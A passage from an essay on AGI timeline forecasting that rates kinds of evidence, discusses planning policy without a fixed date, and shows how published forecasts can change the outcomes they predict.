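People can also misjudge how confident to be. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that better modeling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. At the time, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The agreement between their new methods, which all fed the same model, justified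 less additional confidence than it seemed to.

### Which evidence to rely on

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence that people use when they discuss how soon AGI will arrive.

| Evidence | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI progress needs more than computing power |
| Investment | High | Investors can all be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants are not a neutral sample |
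| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes to inputs matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings are judgments about how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not how well it has predicted anything. The "high" rating for forecasts moving earlier seems generous. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modelers follow much the same news and read one another's forecasts, which partly explains why they agree. Some of the best-known forecasts also moved later in 2025.

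People who expect their AGI forecast to be earlier next year should move it now, because they already have a reason to. Mowshowitz thinks many of those who revised their forecasts in November 2026 were making updates they should have made months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. If he is right, part of the change came from slow reactions, and extrapolating from it would count the same evidence twice.

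### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But a plan depends on the scenario's details. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

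The same review recommends deciding in advance which signs would make a government reconsider its assumptions. Examples include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are harder to observe than they sound, because METR's tasks stop at 30 hours and AI companies hold most of the data on how they do research.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against making the response to a threshold automatic. AI has passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but none alone changed policy dramatically. In their scheme, officials only have to think again when a threshold is reached. This is sensible when the meaning of a threshold is disputed, but it makes the threshold easy to ignore.

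The signs officials can wait for depend on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, even before its release. Officials can adjust labor policy once they see job losses or falling wages. But retraining programs and better unemployment insurance may take years to set up, so some of that work must start before the losses do.

People often argue for planning around early dates because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early still has skilled evaluators and better measurements. But early preparation has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Rules can favor large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions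 that people never attempted. Taken far enough, the argument would also justify almost any amount of spending.

Mowshowitz proposes treating a plan as bad if it needs more time than AGI arriving in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later arrival. Sarma and colleagues similarly favor measures that are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI systems.

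Such policies make a precise probability less necessary, but they still require a rough one. The table gives invented losses, in billions of dollars, for three policies.

| Policy | Loss if AGI arrives by 2030 | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency program now | 20 | 20 |
| Build testing capacity and expand it if warning signs appear | 35 | 5 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability of AGI by 2030, the expected losses are 20 for the emergency program, 5 + 30p for building capacity and 100p for waiting. Building capacity has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 7% and 50%, so two officials who put the chance at 10% and 45% can agree on what to do. An official who says 1% should wait, and one who says 60% should start the emergency program.

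Real estimates extend beyond both limits. Davidson's formula gives about 1% for the years 2027 through 2030, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that an AI satisfying almost any definition of AGI will arrive before 2028. Whether a policy counts as robust depends on which estimates it has to cover. Leaving out the highest or lowest requires judging how probable they are, and so does following the advice to plan for "plausible" scenarios. In this example, though, officials only have to decide whether the probability is between 7% and 50%, which is much easier than choosing between 23% and 27%.

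A government also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what its own actions would change. A 20% chance of AGI by 2030 doesn't show that. Alexander counts conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Moore's law became a target for the chip industry, and the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped chipmakers, investors and governments plan their research and spending. Sarma and colleagues point out that such shared expectations can be useful, and that AGI forecasts could similarly help people coordinate safety research.

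If forecasts also attract money that brings AGI closer, accuracy becomes harder to define. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten points in a published forecast attract enough investment to add five points to the real chance. If a forecaster publishes 20%, the chance rises to 30%, and the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of 40% stays correct after publication, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. To be accurate, a forecaster would have to predict how readers will respond as well as how AI will develop.

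Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their November forecast that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same update they urged companies and governments to bring one about. If companies slow down and AI able to replace human researchers doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will be able to score the forecast, because its condition will not have been met. Critics may still count it as a failed prediction, and the forecasters may say their warning worked.
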